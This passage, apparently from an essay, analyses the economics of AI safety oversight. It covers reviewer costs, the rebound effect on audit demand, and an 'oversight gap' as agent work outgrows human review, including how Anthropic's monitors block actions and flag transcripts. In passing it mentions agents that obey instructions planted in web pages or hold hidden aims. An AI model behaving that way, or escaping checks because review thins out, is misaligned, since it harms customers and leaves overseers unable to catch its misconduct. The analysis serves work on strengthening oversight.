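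Expert reviewers of AI systems are like the musicians. They could earn more in work that AI makes more productive, perhaps at one of the companies whose models they review. Suppose their pay rises by 20% a year while the price of search falls as before. The job costs $30.15 after one year, $29.27 after two and $34.60 after three. In the third year, higher pay adds over $5 to the cost, while cheaper search saves less than fifty cents.

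An evaluator that refuses to match the pay reviewers could get elsewhere may lose them. Raising pay doesn't create more reviewers in the short run, since the work takes years to learn, but it could attract people from related fields such as security and statistics. Better evidence and better tools for reading transcripts could also limit the rising cost of review by making reviewers more productive.

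### The rebound effect

When something gets cheaper, people often use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Similarly, if audits became cheaper, a developer that could previously afford to audit only finished models might start auditing every version it trains.

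In the original example, the price per job falls to about a fifth in two years. How many more jobs developers then order depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity:

| Elasticity of demand | Number of jobs | Total spending | Hours of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 80% | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | Down 55% | 2.2 times |
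| 1 | 4.9 times | Unchanged | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 24 times | 4.9 times | 24 times |

In this example, automating search never reduces the need for judgment, and increases it whenever a lower price leads developers to buy more assurance. Even developers whose spending on assurance falls by more than half need more than twice as many hours from reviewers. Ten times as many jobs would need ten times the reviewer hours, however cheap search becomes.

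Suppose an evaluator has ten reviewers who handle 100,000 jobs a year, and the jobs cost $10 million at the original price. Two years later the same jobs cost about $2 million. The $8 million saved could pay 40 more reviewers, enough for nearly 500,000 jobs in all. If the evaluator can't find the extra reviewers, it still does 100,000 jobs and can't use the $8 million to get more reviewed. It could run more searches than its reviewers can handle, but that would create a backlog like the one in Anthropic's vulnerability ledger.

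### The oversight gap

The need for assurance also grows as agents do more work that somebody has to check. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, which includes people's expertise and time, and monitoring tools. An organization may leave capacity unused, for example because checking would be expensive or delay a release.

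Automation both narrows and widens the gap. Agents free researchers to spend more time on oversight, keep detailed logs of their work and can run monitoring systems around the clock. More capable agents might also make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more experiments and code to review, and people who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge to spot errors. Faster progress can also raise the stakes of each decision, because the next model may be a bigger step up from the last.

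Oversight can therefore grow quickly and still fall behind. Suppose a company's agents do 100 units of work and it adequately oversees 90 units. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If this company's agents did 4.6 times as much work and its oversight tripled, it would adequately oversee 270 of 460 units. The share it oversees would fall from 90% to 59%, and the work without adequate oversight would grow from 10 units to 190.

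Machines already do much of the checking at Anthropic, according to the company's figures. In August 2026, its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. People see the 50 or so with the highest priority. If each takes half an hour to read, those 50 take 25 hours a week, and reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working full time.

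If the ranking is good, the 50 transcripts people read include those that most need their attention, so the small number isn't by itself a sign of negligence. But if agent activity grows tenfold and people still read 50, the system must pick one flagged transcript in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000, and people will be less likely to see a serious case that it ranks too low. Anthropic's agents are quickly taking on more work. IT之家 reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

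A company can tell whether its agents are getting worse by estimating how common misconduct is from a fixed sample of transcripts, so the amount of human reading doesn't have to grow with the agents' work. But a fixed sample will almost certainly miss a single dangerous act among a hundred million, so a company that cares mainly about preventing such acts needs oversight that grows with the work.

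Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track where researchers' time goes, how often AI influences important decisions, and how many defects escaped review in past work. Together, these measures could show whether the gap is widening. If a company's agents were making more of the important decisions while its reviewers were missing more defects, the company would have good reason to slow down.

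### Why developers would buy more assurance

Lower prices increase assurance only if developers want more of it. A developer that has to meet a fixed standard, such as a set number of audits before each release, can meet it for less and keep the savings. Its elasticity of demand for assurance is close to zero, so a 13-fold fall in the price of search does not improve safety. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could also spend the time they save on advancing capabilities, which would create more work to oversee.

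As assurance gets cheaper, demand for it should grow more where it helps sell the product. Customers lose money when an agent obeys instructions planted in a web page, so developers have a commercial reason to test for prompt injection and will probably do more of it. The same is true of misconduct that visibly interferes with a company's own research. Developers have no such reason to test for hidden aims in a model that works well, because neither their customers nor their researchers notice anything wrong.

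Cheaper search also does little for a developer whose main concern is time. If the price of an audit falls from $100 to $20 but people still need two weeks to interpret the results, a company racing to release a model is delayed just as long. The company might buy more auditing if agents shortened the interpretation, or if its competitors had to wait too. One advantage of pacing rules that apply to every company is that none would lose its place by checking more carefully.

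Outside pressure can raise demand for assurance. Laws that require audits set a minimum, but those audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety research would do more, because a company couldn't keep the savings when prices fall. Suppose Anthropic kept safety research at 6% of its research compute budget and spent that share on AI workers. If the budget quadrupled in a year and the price of AI workers fell 13-fold, it could buy 52 times as much AI labor of the same quality. It would need a way to use that labor without 52 times as many people to judge the results, and it would have to decide in advance which findings would delay a release.
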